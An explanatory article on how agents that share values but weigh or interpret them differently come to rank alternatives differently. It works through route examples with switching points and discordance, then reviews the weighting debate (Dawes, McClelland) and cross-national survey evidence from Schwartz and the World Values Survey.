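# How agents with different value systems disagree about which alternatives are best aligned

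## What are values, value groundings and value systems?

Researchers in value alignment study whether agents' actions fit the ideals people care about, such as safety, fairness or efficiency. An agent can be a person, or software acting for itself or on a person's behalf. Much of the difficulty arises when members of a group name the same ideals but still disagree about what to do.

Two travellers are driving to the same town. Both care only about getting there quickly and burning little fuel. They agree that the road through the city centre is quicker and that the motorway takes a little longer but uses much less fuel. One drives through the centre and the other takes the motorway, because speed matters more to the first traveller than to the second.

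### The terms and their formal versions

Most of the vocabulary for describing such cases comes from *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), which presents software that learns people's values from their choices.

An **alternative** is anything the agents compare, such as a route for the travellers, or a policy or its outcome for a government. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call this an "entity". When a choice takes many steps, as when a driver picks a road at every junction, they compare "trajectories", which are whole sequences of states and actions.

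A **value** is a named abstract ideal that guides choice. Formally, it is at first just a label in a list V = {v_1, ..., v_m}, and it has no meaning until someone defines it for a particular setting. For example, sustainability might mean litres of fuel used when the alternatives are car routes, but that definition would be of little use in a hospital.

**Alignment with a value** is how far an alternative promotes that one value. The least demanding way to record it is a weak order, which ranks all the alternatives and allows ties. The notation e ≼_v e′ means that e′ is at least as well aligned with value v as e is. An alignment function A_v is more demanding because it gives every alternative a number, with e ≼_v e′ exactly when A_v(e) ≤ A_v(e′). For speed, A_v could be negative travel time, so that quicker routes score higher. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask people only for comparisons,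 which seems sensible because few drivers could put a number on a road's safety, but most could say which of two roads seems safer.

A **value grounding** collects these judgements for every value on the list. It is either a set of m weak orders or, if the judgements are numerical, the vector G = (A_1, ..., A_m), which gives each route a score for speed, a score for fuel, and so on. The two travellers have the same grounding, but it doesn't specify which score matters more.

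That is the job of the **weights**, W = (w_1, ..., w_m), which are positive numbers summing to 1, one for each value. An agent's **value system** is the overall ranking of the alternatives that results from putting the weights and the grounding together. The function that represents it is a weighted sum:

W · G(e) = w_1 A_1(e) + w_2 A_2(e) + ... + w_m A_m(e)

The agent prefers whichever alternative has the higher total.

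The weighted sum is a fairly strong assumption. A longer treatment, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), first allows any rule for combining the scores and then narrows it to a sum. A sum lets a large gain on a minor value make up for a small loss on a major one. Some other researchers have agents consult their values strictly in order of importance, which rules out such compensation. The sum also excludes agents that want to see a value demoted.

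Weights mean little without the units of the scores they multiply. Switching from hours to minutes makes every time score sixty times larger, so the same weights then favour speed much more strongly. The value system is the ranking, not the numbers behind it, so two agents with somewhat different weights can have the same value system over a given set of routes.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues hypothesise that their model can reproduce the results of human deliberation closely enough for a software agent to use, but they do not claim that people reason as the model does. The model judges alternatives only by their consequences, and they acknowledge the view in moral psychology that quick intuition drives most moral judgement. They leave testing their hypothesis in real settings to later work.

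### Two sources of disagreement

The travellers disagree because they weight the values differently, though they agree on what each value means. People can also disagree because they mean different things by the same value name, and then their weights may be irrelevant.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example that shows both. Four friends are choosing between a private car and car sharing. They have agreed to consider power, tradition and safety, and each of them scores both options on each value from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). One friend gives the private car 7 on all three values and car sharing 1 on all three. Another gives the reverse scores. These two will disagree whatever weights they give the values, even if their weights are identical, because any weighted average of three sevens is 7 and any weighted average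 of three ones is 1.

For a third member of the group, the choice is closer and depends on how he weights the values. He thinks he drives badly, so he scores car sharing above a private car on safety. He also scores it higher on tradition, because he is used to carpooling. But a private car would let him decide where to go and when, so he gives it 6 on power and car sharing only 2. He gives safety a weight of 0.6 and tradition and power 0.2 each, so car sharing scores 4.4 overall and the private car 3.6. If he gave power more than a third of the total weight, the private car would score higher.

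"Different meanings" covers several rather different things:

- The bad driver's score for safety reflects a belief about himself. He may understand the word exactly as his friends do, and a driving instructor could in principle change his mind.
- Convention can differ. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, use the example of respect at a funeral, which in Western cultures calls for black clothes and in Asian cultures for other dress, white for instance.
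- The concept itself can differ. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that one person may understand fairness as balanced give and take and another as an equal distribution of workload.
- Even people who agree on the concept may measure it differently. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, points out that economists have formalised income inequality alone as the Gini index, the Palma ratio, the Theil index and many other formulas.

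A grounding records all of these in the same way, as a different order or score. This is enough to work out how each agent ranks the alternatives. It is less helpful for resolving the disagreement, because evidence might settle the first kind but is unlikely to settle the second or third.

An observer who sees only the final choice often cannot tell which source led to it. A driver who takes the motorway may care a lot about fuel, or may believe that the motorway is quicker. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore use two types of comparison from each agent: which of two alternatives is better aligned with one named value, and which of the two the agent prefers overall.

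### Two usages of "value system"

The term "value system" has two meanings in this field, and the difference is easy to miss because the papers cite one another.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues distinguish what values mean, which a grounding specifies, from how important they are, which a value system specifies relative to a grounding. Their most recent version, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), allows each agent its own grounding but assumes that one social grounding is close to all of them. They make this assumption partly because they think people nearly agree on what the values mean in many domains, such as medicine. Their second reason, which doesn't depend on the first, is that agents' value systems couldn't be compared without a common grounding.

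Lera-Leri and colleagues include both the meanings of values and their importance in the value system. For every value, an agent has two judgement functions, one for how praiseworthy it is to perform an action and one for how praiseworthy it is not to perform it, each ranging from −1 to 1. The value system also contains a table of preferences between values, in which 0.5 means indifference and 0.75, for instance, means a fairly clear preference for environmental protection over economic development. A later article, *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), lists four things that a value system must include: the relevant values, the alternatives, the individual's view of how far each alternative promotes or demotes each value, and the individual's preferences over the values. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues follow this wider usage, representing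 the meanings as a matrix of scores and the importance as a vector of weights.

The statement "these two agents have different value systems" can therefore mean different things. As Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the term, the agents share one understanding of the values but rank some alternatives differently. As Lera-Leri and colleagues use it, the agents could have identical priorities but interpret "respect" differently, or could even rank every alternative the same way for different reasons. The narrower sense, an overall ranking built from a grounding and weights, is more useful for measuring disagreement because two rankings of the same alternatives can always be compared pair by pair.

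### Where the ideas come from

The emphasis on importance is the older part and comes from psychology. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society reproduces Milton Rokeach's 1973 definition of a value as an enduring belief that some way of acting or some state of life is preferable to its opposite. He defined a value system as an organisation of such beliefs "along a continuum of relative importance", and his survey asked people to put lists of values in order. A value system in his sense is a ranking of values, but not yet a ranking of routes or policies.

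Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic values has become one of the most widely used in the field, kept the ordering and added more about how it works. Schwartz (2022) describes values as desirable goals that apply across situations, that serve as standards for judging actions, policies and people, and that each person orders by importance. Almost any action bears on more than one value, and the trade-off among the competing values guides behaviour. The weighted sum roughly represents this trade-off.

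The psychology does not supply a grounding. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz names a central goal for each of ten broad values. The goal of security, for example, is the safety, harmony and stability of society, relationships and oneself. A definition this general works across cultures, as a psychologist running international surveys needs it to, but the four friends can't use it to decide whether to share a car.

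Computer scientists had to fill that gap because a program cannot act on a label. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, a position paper that starts from Schwartz, proposes to give software agents permanent goals that stand for the values. It places compliance with each goal on a scale from complete neglect to full compliance. A human designer chooses the goals, and may give different agents different goals for the same value. The agents then have to negotiate the rules that will apply to all of them.

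This kind of work is now called value awareness. Osman defines a value-aware AI as one that identifies and understands a person's value system, abides by it, and uses it to explain its own and others' behaviour. One application Osman describes, with the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, is a system to give medical staff feedback on how well their possible actions fit four principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice.

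An agent that is to abide by people's value systems has to find out what they are. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this value inference and divide it into three steps:

1. Identify the values that are relevant to the decision. General lists such as Schwartz's tend to be too broad for this, and not every basic value matters in every context.
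2. Estimate how each person prioritises those values. Questionnaires often produce hypothetical answers that don't match real behaviour, while behaviour leaves the values implicit. Priorities also shift with context: someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic.
3. Aggregate the individual value systems into one for the group. If people cluster around several different positions, a single consensus may represent none of them.

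In Liscio and colleagues' description, the second step ranks a list of values by importance. None of the three steps is devoted to identifying what each person takes the values to mean. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make the same criticism, saying that value inference leaves out what they call value learning, the task of working out from examples how well different decisions align with a value. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues add people's interpretations to the second and third steps when they restate the process.

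### Whose ranking does an agent follow?

This is harder when an agent serves more than one person. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that AI agents often represent the interests of several parties at once, whose perspectives are sometimes irreconcilable. Developers usually train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which means collecting people's judgements of a model's answers and training the model towards the answers people favour. This method does not make the choice between conflicting perspectives explicit. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that it mainly fits models to average preferences and hides legitimate differences between people and groups, although developers could in principle combine feedback in ways that preserve them. An agent that averaged the two travellers'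 preferences would still have to choose a road that one of them did not prefer.

Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen called Amber, who takes part in an online consultation on Covid-19 rules. Her software agent detects that its estimate of her value system differs greatly from the estimate for society. They suggest three explanations: the list of values omits something she cares about, the system has misinterpreted her behaviour, or the aggregation went wrong. A fourth possibility is that Amber has the same priorities as everyone else but means something different by "safety". An agent that records only priorities could not detect this, and might well report that she cares less about safety than her neighbours do.

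The right fix depends on the source of the disagreement. A navigation app could serve both travellers with one set of route data and a slider between time and fuel. A slider would not help the two friends who score the private car 7 and 1 for safety, because they disagree about the score itself. The designer would have to store a separate score for each friend, or choose one score and accept that the other friend will think the app is wrong about safety.

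## How do different weights on the same values change the ranking of alternatives?

A slider between time and fuel is useful to the two travellers only if moving it changes the recommended route, and over much of its range it may not. The scores Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give for two such routes are enough to calculate exactly where the recommendation changes.

The two values are efficiency, measured as negative travel time, and sustainability, measured as a negative cost based on fuel use. Scores closer to zero are better. Route 1 goes through the city centre and scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability. Route 2 uses the motorway and scores −2.1 for efficiency and −1.2 for sustainability.

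### The switching point

Let w be an agent's weight on efficiency, which leaves 1 − w for sustainability. Route 1 is better by 0.3 on efficiency and route 2 is better by 0.8 on sustainability. Route 2 therefore has the higher total when

0.8(1 − w) > 0.3w, which means w < 8/11, or about 0.73.

The same method works for any two alternatives that each score higher on one of two values. Their ranking switches when the weight on the first value equals the gap on the second value divided by the sum of the two gaps.

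Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider an agent that gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1. Route 1, through the city centre, scores −5.6 and route 2 scores −5.4, so the agent takes route 2 even though it is slower and speed matters more to the agent. The agent's normalised weight on efficiency is 2/3. To prefer route 1, it would need a normalised weight above 0.73, which means weighting efficiency about 2.7 times as heavily as sustainability.

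Weights depend on units, so "double" means only that the agent would give up one unit of efficiency for more than two units of sustainability. The figure of 0.73 also holds only for these units.

Two agents disagree about which route is best when their weights fall on opposite sides of the switching point. If each agent's weight is independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that they disagree is 2 × 8/11 × 3/11 = 48/121, or about 0.40. Real weights are unlikely to be spread so evenly. For example, if everyone's weight on efficiency lay between 0.1 and 0.7, they would all take the motorway even though their priorities differed a lot.

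### A third route

Route 3, invented here to extend the original example, scores (−2.0, −1.8). It ties with route 1 at w = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and with route 2 at w = 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86. These two switching points and the first one divide the possible weights into four ranges.

| Weight on efficiency | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | Route 2, route 3, route 1 |
| 0.50 to 0.73 | Route 2, route 1, route 3 |
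| 0.73 to 0.86 | Route 1, route 2, route 3 |
| Above 0.86 | Route 1, route 3, route 2 |

Only these four of the six possible orderings of the three routes can occur. The other two put route 3 first. It is perhaps surprising that route 3 can never come first, because it uses less fuel than route 1 and takes less time than route 2, so neither route beats it on both values.

A mixture of routes 1 and 2 would beat route 3. A driver who took route 2 on two days out of three and route 1 on the third would average −2.0 on efficiency, the same as route 3, and about −1.47 on sustainability, which is better than route 3's −1.8. The mixture's weighted sum always lies between those of routes 1 and 2, so at least one of them always scores higher than route 3.

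Linear weights allow a smaller share of the possible rankings as the number of alternatives grows. With two values, each pair of alternatives switches order at most once as weight shifts from one value to the other, so n alternatives have at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 strict rankings. Ten routes therefore have at most 46 rankings, out of more than 3.6 million possible ones. If a driver ranks route 3 first, no weights on this grounding can explain it, so the driver must score the routes differently or combine the scores in some other way.

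### Discordance

"They disagree" is a crude description once there are more than two alternatives. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure disagreement with **discordance**, the share of compared pairs that two rankings order differently. For a set S of pairs, the discordance of rankings ≼¹ and ≼² is

d_S(≼¹, ≼²) = (number of pairs in S that ≼¹ and ≼² order differently) / |S|

It runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for exactly opposite ones. The three routes make three pairs, so the calculations are short:

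- Agents with efficiency weights of 0.3 and 0.6 disagree only about routes 1 and 3. Their discordance is 1/3.
- Agents at 0.3 and 0.8 also disagree about routes 1 and 2, so their discordance is 2/3.
- Agents at 0.3 and 0.9 rank the routes in opposite orders, and their discordance is 1.

Two agents' discordance depends on how many switching points lie between their weights, so the size of the gap between the weights is a poor guide to it. Agents with weights of 0.05 and 0.45 have a discordance of 0, while agents with weights of 0.72 and 0.74 have a discordance of 1/3.

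Kendall's tau distance is the number of pairs that appear in opposite orders in two rankings. When S contains every pair of the n alternatives once and there are no ties, discordance d is this distance divided by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. Kendall's tau correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, is then 1 − 2d.

Discordance depends on which pairs are in S. If the agents at 0.3 and 0.6 had compared only routes 1 and 2, their discordance would have been 0. A discordance figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the agents compared.

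### When different weights cause no disagreement

There are two conditions under which weights cannot matter, as long as they are all positive.

If one alternative is best on every value, every agent puts it first. The agents may still disagree about the rest of the list.

If the alternatives rank in the same order on every value, the agents agree on the whole ranking. An alternative that scores at least as well as another on each value also scores at least as well on any positive weighted sum of the values. For example, if faster roads always used less fuel, the two travellers would rank the roads the same way.

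Real values are rarely perfectly correlated, but a partial correlation can have nearly the same effect. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated drivers on a network of 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai. The drivers cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Fuel use tended to be lower on faster roads, so sustainability and efficiency were positively correlated.

One type of driver gave efficiency (speed) a weight of 0.67, comfort 0.33 and sustainability (fuel use) 0. Another weighted all three equally. Over 1,000 sample trips, the two types had almost the same average sustainability scores, −6.798 and −6.796, and the same average efficiency score, −4.819. These averages could hide some differences in their routes.

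The same correlation made it hard to infer the weights from the routes. For the first type of driver, the software learned weights of about 0.15 for sustainability, 0.41 for comfort and 0.45 for efficiency. These weights are quite far from the true ones, but they reproduced the driver's chosen routes exactly. The true and learned weights also ranked 95% of randomly selected pairs of routes, including bad routes, the same way, a discordance of about 0.05.

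In their other simulation, of a firefighter in a burning high-rise, the values conflict. Professionalism means following good practice, such as waiting for the right equipment, and proximity means saving as many people as possible even under hard conditions. Moving all the weight from proximity to professionalism raised the average professionalism score from 4.26 to 4.89 and lowered the proximity score from 3.51 to 2.91. Each intermediate change in the weights also changed both scores.

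### The argument that exact weights hardly matter

In the 1970s, some psychologists argued that exact weights are usually unimportant. They were asking how much accuracy one loses by using the wrong weights for a single purpose, but the same mathematics applies to two people who weight the same values differently. If replacing one person's weights with the other's hardly changes the results, the two people disagree very little.

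Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, considered formulas that predict an outcome from several measures, as when a university predicts students' grades from their test scores. He argued that equal weights could replace the statistically best weights with almost no loss of accuracy. He advised putting the measures on a standard scale and adding them up.

The argument requires that a higher score be better on every measure, and the measures should be positively correlated with each other. Wainer also limited his conclusion to people who are "interested solely in prediction".

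*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collects evidence for the same conclusion. In one study it describes, 80 graduate students tried to predict the first-year grades of other psychology students from ten measures. On average, their predictions correlated 0.33 with the actual grades. Formulas with random weights of the right sign averaged 0.51. Equal weights reached 0.60, and the best possible weights for that sample reached 0.69.

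Dawes explains that accuracy has a "flat maximum", meaning it changes little as the weights move away from their best values. In his example, X and Y are uncorrelated measures on the same standard scale. If one person scores everything by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, their totals still have a correlation of 0.80.

If X and Y are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.80 means that the two people order about one in five pairs of alternatives differently, which is more disagreement than the correlation might suggest. Whether this is a lot depends on what the ranking is for.

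### Why choices are more sensitive than predictions

The main reply was that correlations are usually not positive when people have to choose. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, accepts the mathematics but gives two reasons to expect negative correlations.

First, agents often have to trade one good thing for another. A commuter may want a cheap and quick journey, but the cheap options tend to be slow.

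The second reason applies even when the full list has no such trade-off. Nobody needs weights to reject an option that is worse than another on every value. After those options are removed, each one left (the "Pareto frontier") is better than any other on some value and worse on another. For example, graduate school applicants with higher test scores tend to have higher grades, but the applicants who are hard to compare are those with high scores and low grades, or the reverse.

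McClelland estimates that when there are two criteria, the correlation between them across the remaining options is typically between −0.7 and −1. In one of his calculations, the correlation is −0.93 and a decision maker gives the criteria weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Equal weights would then account for only 12.4% of the variance in that person's ratings.

He also calculates how much value someone loses when an option is chosen using the wrong weights. If the options lie along a quarter-circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), someone with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would choose the option at about (0.95, 0.32), which is worth 0.79 to them. Equal weights would lead to (0.71, 0.71), which is worth 0.71 to them, a loss of about 10%. Reversed weights would lead to (0.32, 0.95), which is worth only 0.47 to them. Two people with these opposite priorities would each lose about 40% if the other chose for both.

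The exact weights may still matter less than the order of importance. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, report a simulation by David Seaver with 1,000 options and five criteria. His main weights fell steeply, from 81 for the first criterion to 1 for the last. Among the 100 options on the frontier, a flatter set in the same order, from 9 to 1, gave totals that correlated at 0.96 with those from the main weights. The correlation was 0.51 for equal weights and −0.27 for the steep weights in reverse order.

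A small change in weights seems to lead to a similar choice when there are many options, but this is less reliable when there are few. For example, agents with efficiency weights of 0.6 and 0.8 both put efficiency first, but one takes the motorway and the other drives through the centre because there is no route in between.

Dawes and McClelland both discuss a real case of this kind. In 1974 the Denver police wanted new handgun ammunition that would more reliably stop an attacker from firing back. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that the proposed bullets would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate 80 bullets on the qualities the two sides cared about.

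McClelland simplifies the problem to stopping effectiveness and severity of injury. He finds that only three of the 80 bullets could ever come first under linear weights:

- If stopping effectiveness has a weight below 0.33, the least injurious bullet wins.
- Between 0.33 and 0.54, a compromise bullet wins.
- Above 0.54, the bullet with the most stopping power wins.

Dawes counts eight bullets on the Pareto frontier. If both counts are right, the other five are like route 3: no linear weights would select them, even though no bullet beats them on both criteria.

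The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones, and the city council accepted the resulting bullet. Dawes presents this as a success for simple addition. However, the compromise could leave someone who disagreed with equal weights worse off. By McClelland's numbers, the compromise bullet is worth 0.45 to a person who gives stopping effectiveness a weight of 0.7, while the most powerful bullet is worth 0.70.

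I think both of them have a point, because the council was really making two decisions.

The standard bullet was worse than the new one on both criteria, so everyone could agree to replace it, whatever their weights. The weights mattered only for choosing among the possible replacements.

### The first choice and the whole ranking

Part of this dispute is about what to measure. Dawes defends correlation because most social choices involve picking the better candidates from a list, and correlation reflects the order of the list well. McClelland replies that a decision is meant to select the best alternative, so the order of the others doesn't matter.

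Different weights on the same values can change which alternative ranks first, even when the total scores are highly correlated. Stillwell and Edwards invent eight cars with random scores on four attributes. Four of the cars are worse than some other car on every attribute, which leaves four worth considering. A buyer with weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 ranks these, from best to worst, as car 3, car 2, car 8 and car 7. Equal weights give car 2, car 3, car 7 and car 8. The two sets of totals have a correlation of 0.90, but equal weights select car 2, which is 17% worse than car 3 by the buyer's own weights.

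The discordance between these rankings is 2/6, or 0.33. Over all eight cars it is 3/28, or 0.11, because both sets of weights rank the bad cars mostly the same way. Adding options that nobody would choose can therefore make a group seem to agree more than it does.

Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, compared three ways of weighting the attributes of 24 cars. The Automobile Club of Southern California had scored the cars on 11 attributes, some of which conflicted, such as fuel economy and acceleration. The three weightings led to different "best" cars.

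Agents can also agree on the first choice but rank the other alternatives differently. With the three routes and evenly spread weights, two agents have different rankings with probability 0.66, but different first choices with probability only 0.40. The agents with weights of 0.3 and 0.6 both take the motorway and might never notice that they disagree. If the motorway closed, one would take route 3 and the other route 1.

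Which measure is more useful depends on the decision. A navigation app that recommends one route needs the first choice to be right. A university that admits fifty applicants needs to know who is in the top fifty, and the order within that group hardly matters. Discordance counts all pairs equally, so swapping the top two of ten options adds 1/45, the same as swapping the bottom two.

### Priority orders and other rules

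So far every agent has added up weighted scores. An agent with a strict priority order instead uses its second value only to break a tie on the first.

An agent with strict priorities ranks the routes 1, 3, 2 if it puts efficiency first and 2, 3, 1 if it puts sustainability first. These rankings are opposites, so two such agents either agree completely about these routes or disagree about every pair. Strict priorities don't produce either of the two moderate rankings in the table.

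For a fixed, finite list of alternatives, steep enough weights can always produce the same ranking as a strict priority order. Here, any efficiency weight above 0.86 does so. But some weightings match no strict priority order, such as that of the agent that counts efficiency double but takes the motorway. One practical advantage of a priority order is that it uses only the order of the scores, so changing hours to minutes has no effect.

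People seem to use different rules to choose between options. The Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting?* describes an experiment on quick choices in which researchers classified 59% of participants as weighing the attributes and 29% as using "take the best", a rule that relies on the most important attribute on which the options differ. The task had correct answers, so this is only indirect evidence about how people handle conflicts between values. But if the finding carries over, two people could agree on the order of importance and still choose differently because they combine the values differently.

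Other rules can even put route 3 first. Suppose an agent rescales each value so that the best route scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Route 1 then scores (1, 0), route 2 scores (0, 1) and route 3 scores about (0.33, 0.25). If the agent judges each route by its weakest score, it will choose route 3, because that is the only route that isn't the worst on either value.

*On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making* (Karanik, Billhardt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general rule that accounts for how important each value is, how far an action promotes it, and how the values interact. It bases the interactions on Schwartz's theory and combines the scores with a Choquet integral, which weights combinations of values as well as single ones.

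Suppose an agent comparing the routes gives efficiency alone an invented weight of 0.2, sustainability alone 0.2, and the two together 1, so that it sees little merit in a route that does well on only one of them. The integral first multiplies the level that both values reach by the joint weight, then adds any excess on one value multiplied by that value's own weight. Routes 1 and 2 each score 0.2. Route 3 scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.083 × 0.2, or about 0.27, and comes first.

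An agent that added the rescaled scores with equal weights would give routes 1 and 2 a total of 0.5 each and route 3 about 0.29. Both agents treat the two values as equally important and agree on every rescaled score, but this agent ranks route 3 last and the other ranks it first. If the separate weights add up to 1, the Choquet integral for two values reduces to the ordinary weighted sum.

Karanik and colleagues illustrate their model with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. The example demonstrates that the model can evaluate decisions, but it isn't evidence that people's values interact as the model assumes.

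### What the weighted sum leaves out

One good reason to keep the weighted sum is that it lets software use standard planning methods. A route's total score is the sum of the scores of its road segments, so the software can apply the weights to each segment separately. This doesn't work for a rule like "judge each route by its weakest score", because the weakest value is only known once the route is complete.

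Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the sum cannot represent some complex preferences. A neural network could combine the scores more flexibly, but would make it much harder to see what an agent cares about. Their model also assumes that other motives, such as personal needs and goals, only break ties between options that an agent's values rank equally, so a driver who takes the city route to pick up a child from school would appear to care a great deal about efficiency.

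Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also give the example of a driver who generally favours efficiency but switches to sustainability on entering a densely populated area. No single slider position would describe this driver. They suggest using different linear weights under different, explicitly stated conditions, which would keep the weights readable. Two drivers could then agree on the weights for town and for the motorway and still disagree about a route because they draw the boundary of the town in different places.

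## What evidence shows that people weigh values differently?

The route examples start from known weights, but nobody can observe real people's weights directly. Researchers infer them from questionnaires, from choices between outcomes and, more recently, from choices between answers written by AI models. They find a lot of variation with all of these methods. It is harder to tell how much of it comes from different priorities, because people also use rating scales differently, hold different factual beliefs and sometimes answer carelessly.

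### Surveys of value priorities

The Schwartz Value Survey lists 56 or 57 values, each with a short explanation. People rate each one as a guiding principle in their own lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") through 0 (not important) to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Researchers average 45 of the ratings into scores for Schwartz's ten broad values.

These scores rank a person's values by importance, but they are not quite weights. Someone who gives security 6 and stimulation 3 doesn't necessarily think security counts twice as much, and the ratings don't show how much of one they would give up for more of the other.

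Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, argued that the ten values form a circle in which neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are compatible and values on opposite sides conflict. He tested this on 97 samples from 44 countries. Power and achievement sit opposite benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Self-direction and stimulation sit opposite security, conformity and tradition. If the theory is right, someone who cares unusually strongly about power will tend to care relatively little about universalism.

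Schwartz's circular model of values does not fit everywhere. Across 318 studies that used his questionnaires, two of eight clusters of countries showed a single dimension instead. This may be partly because rating abstract words on a nine-point scale is an odd task for someone with little schooling. The newer Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people and asks respondents how similar they are to each one. *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values*, by Schwartz, Melech and colleagues, used this questionnaire and found a structure close to the theoretical one among 3,210 South Africans, 5,867 Italians and 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14.

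Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, looked for similarities between nations, while most research with these surveys looked for differences. They used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, along with samples of about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 students from 54.

Benevolence ranked first on average across the 13 national samples. Self-direction and universalism tied for second, followed by security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power. The students' average order reversed only two of the 45 pairs, putting achievement above security and conformity. Each nation's ratings correlated with the mean of the other twelve at 0.92 on average, ranging from 0.80 for Chile to 0.97 for white South Africans.

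The main exception was black African samples, which put conformity first and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. African student samples had an average correlation of only 0.73 with the worldwide pattern. They seem to share a different order of priorities, since their average correlation with the rest of their region was 0.94. Some of the African data were unreliable, which would lower the correlation with the worldwide pattern, but unreliable data would also make the African samples differ from one another.

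Ratings like these have two weaknesses. People in some countries give high ratings more readily, whatever they are rating, so Schwartz and Bardi shifted every sample's ratings to the same overall average before comparing them. People might also claim admirable values they don't hold. But Schwartz and Bardi cite research from about twenty countries in which the ratings were related to behaviour, including voting, consumer purchases and choice of medical specialty. They also cite evidence from Finland and Israel that people who try to make a good impression do not systematically rate values as more important. This makes it unlikely that the ratings are insincere, although their relationship with behaviour may be too weak to predict what one person will do.

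### Why nations can agree when their people do not

A correlation of 0.92 between national averages is very weak evidence that two people will agree. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the drivers give efficiency a weight of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.4. Both national averages are 0.65, but within each country the two halves rank the three routes from the earlier example in opposite orders. A driver with the average weight would rank route 2 first, then route 1, then route 3, and no driver in either country has that ranking.

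Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke similarly object to describing a culture by its average member. They argue that the average doesn't show accurately enough which values go together or conflict for individuals in that culture, and propose using the whole distribution of people's values instead.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, studied agreement between countries and within them. They used three sources, each with a different way of measuring values:

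- the Schwartz Value Survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries
- the World Values Survey, with 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries.

Researchers found more consensus than disagreement about values across countries and concluded that culture does not strongly determine them. People nearly everywhere agreed that values to do with autonomy, relatedness and competence were important. Only conformity showed the pattern expected of a value shared within a culture but not with outsiders.

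Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out two artefacts as explanations. One is response style, such as a habit of choosing high numbers. The other is the reference-group effect, in which people rate themselves against their neighbours. A fairly traditional person in a very traditional village might report caring little about tradition, which would make the village look more like the rest of the world than it is.

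Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, put numbers on the split for the most recent wave of the World Values Survey, with 87,882 people in 59 countries. For each question, they calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all the variation in answers that lies between countries:

ρ = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

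A share of ρ means that the typical (root-mean-square) gap between two people from different countries is 1/√(1 − ρ) times the gap between two people from the same country. The last column of the table gives this ratio for the shares that Palikot and colleagues report.

| Subject of the questions | Share of variation between countries | Extra gap between people from different countries |
|---|---|---|
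| Science and technology | 9% | about 5% |
| Economy | 13% | about 7% |
| Corruption; migration | 17% each | about 10% |
| Religion | 26% | about 16% |
| Sexuality | 31% | about 20% |

Even on sexuality, two strangers from the same country typically differ almost as much as two from different countries. A software agent that guessed its user's priorities from their nationality would therefore often be badly wrong.

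These shares probably exaggerate how much people in the same country disagree. Careless answers cancel out in an average over a thousand people, but they still add to the variation between individuals. If half of the variation within countries on sexuality were noise, differences between countries would account for 47% of the remaining variation, not 31%.

### Have countries moved apart since 1981?

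The World Values Survey began in 1981 and has completed seven waves. Forty of its questions about values appear in every wave. Seventy-six countries have taken part at least twice, with 406,185 respondents between them. Countries' average answers have moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions.

Countries have diverged most on tolerance and obedience. Between the first survey wave and the last, the spread of national averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in its most recent one, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%.

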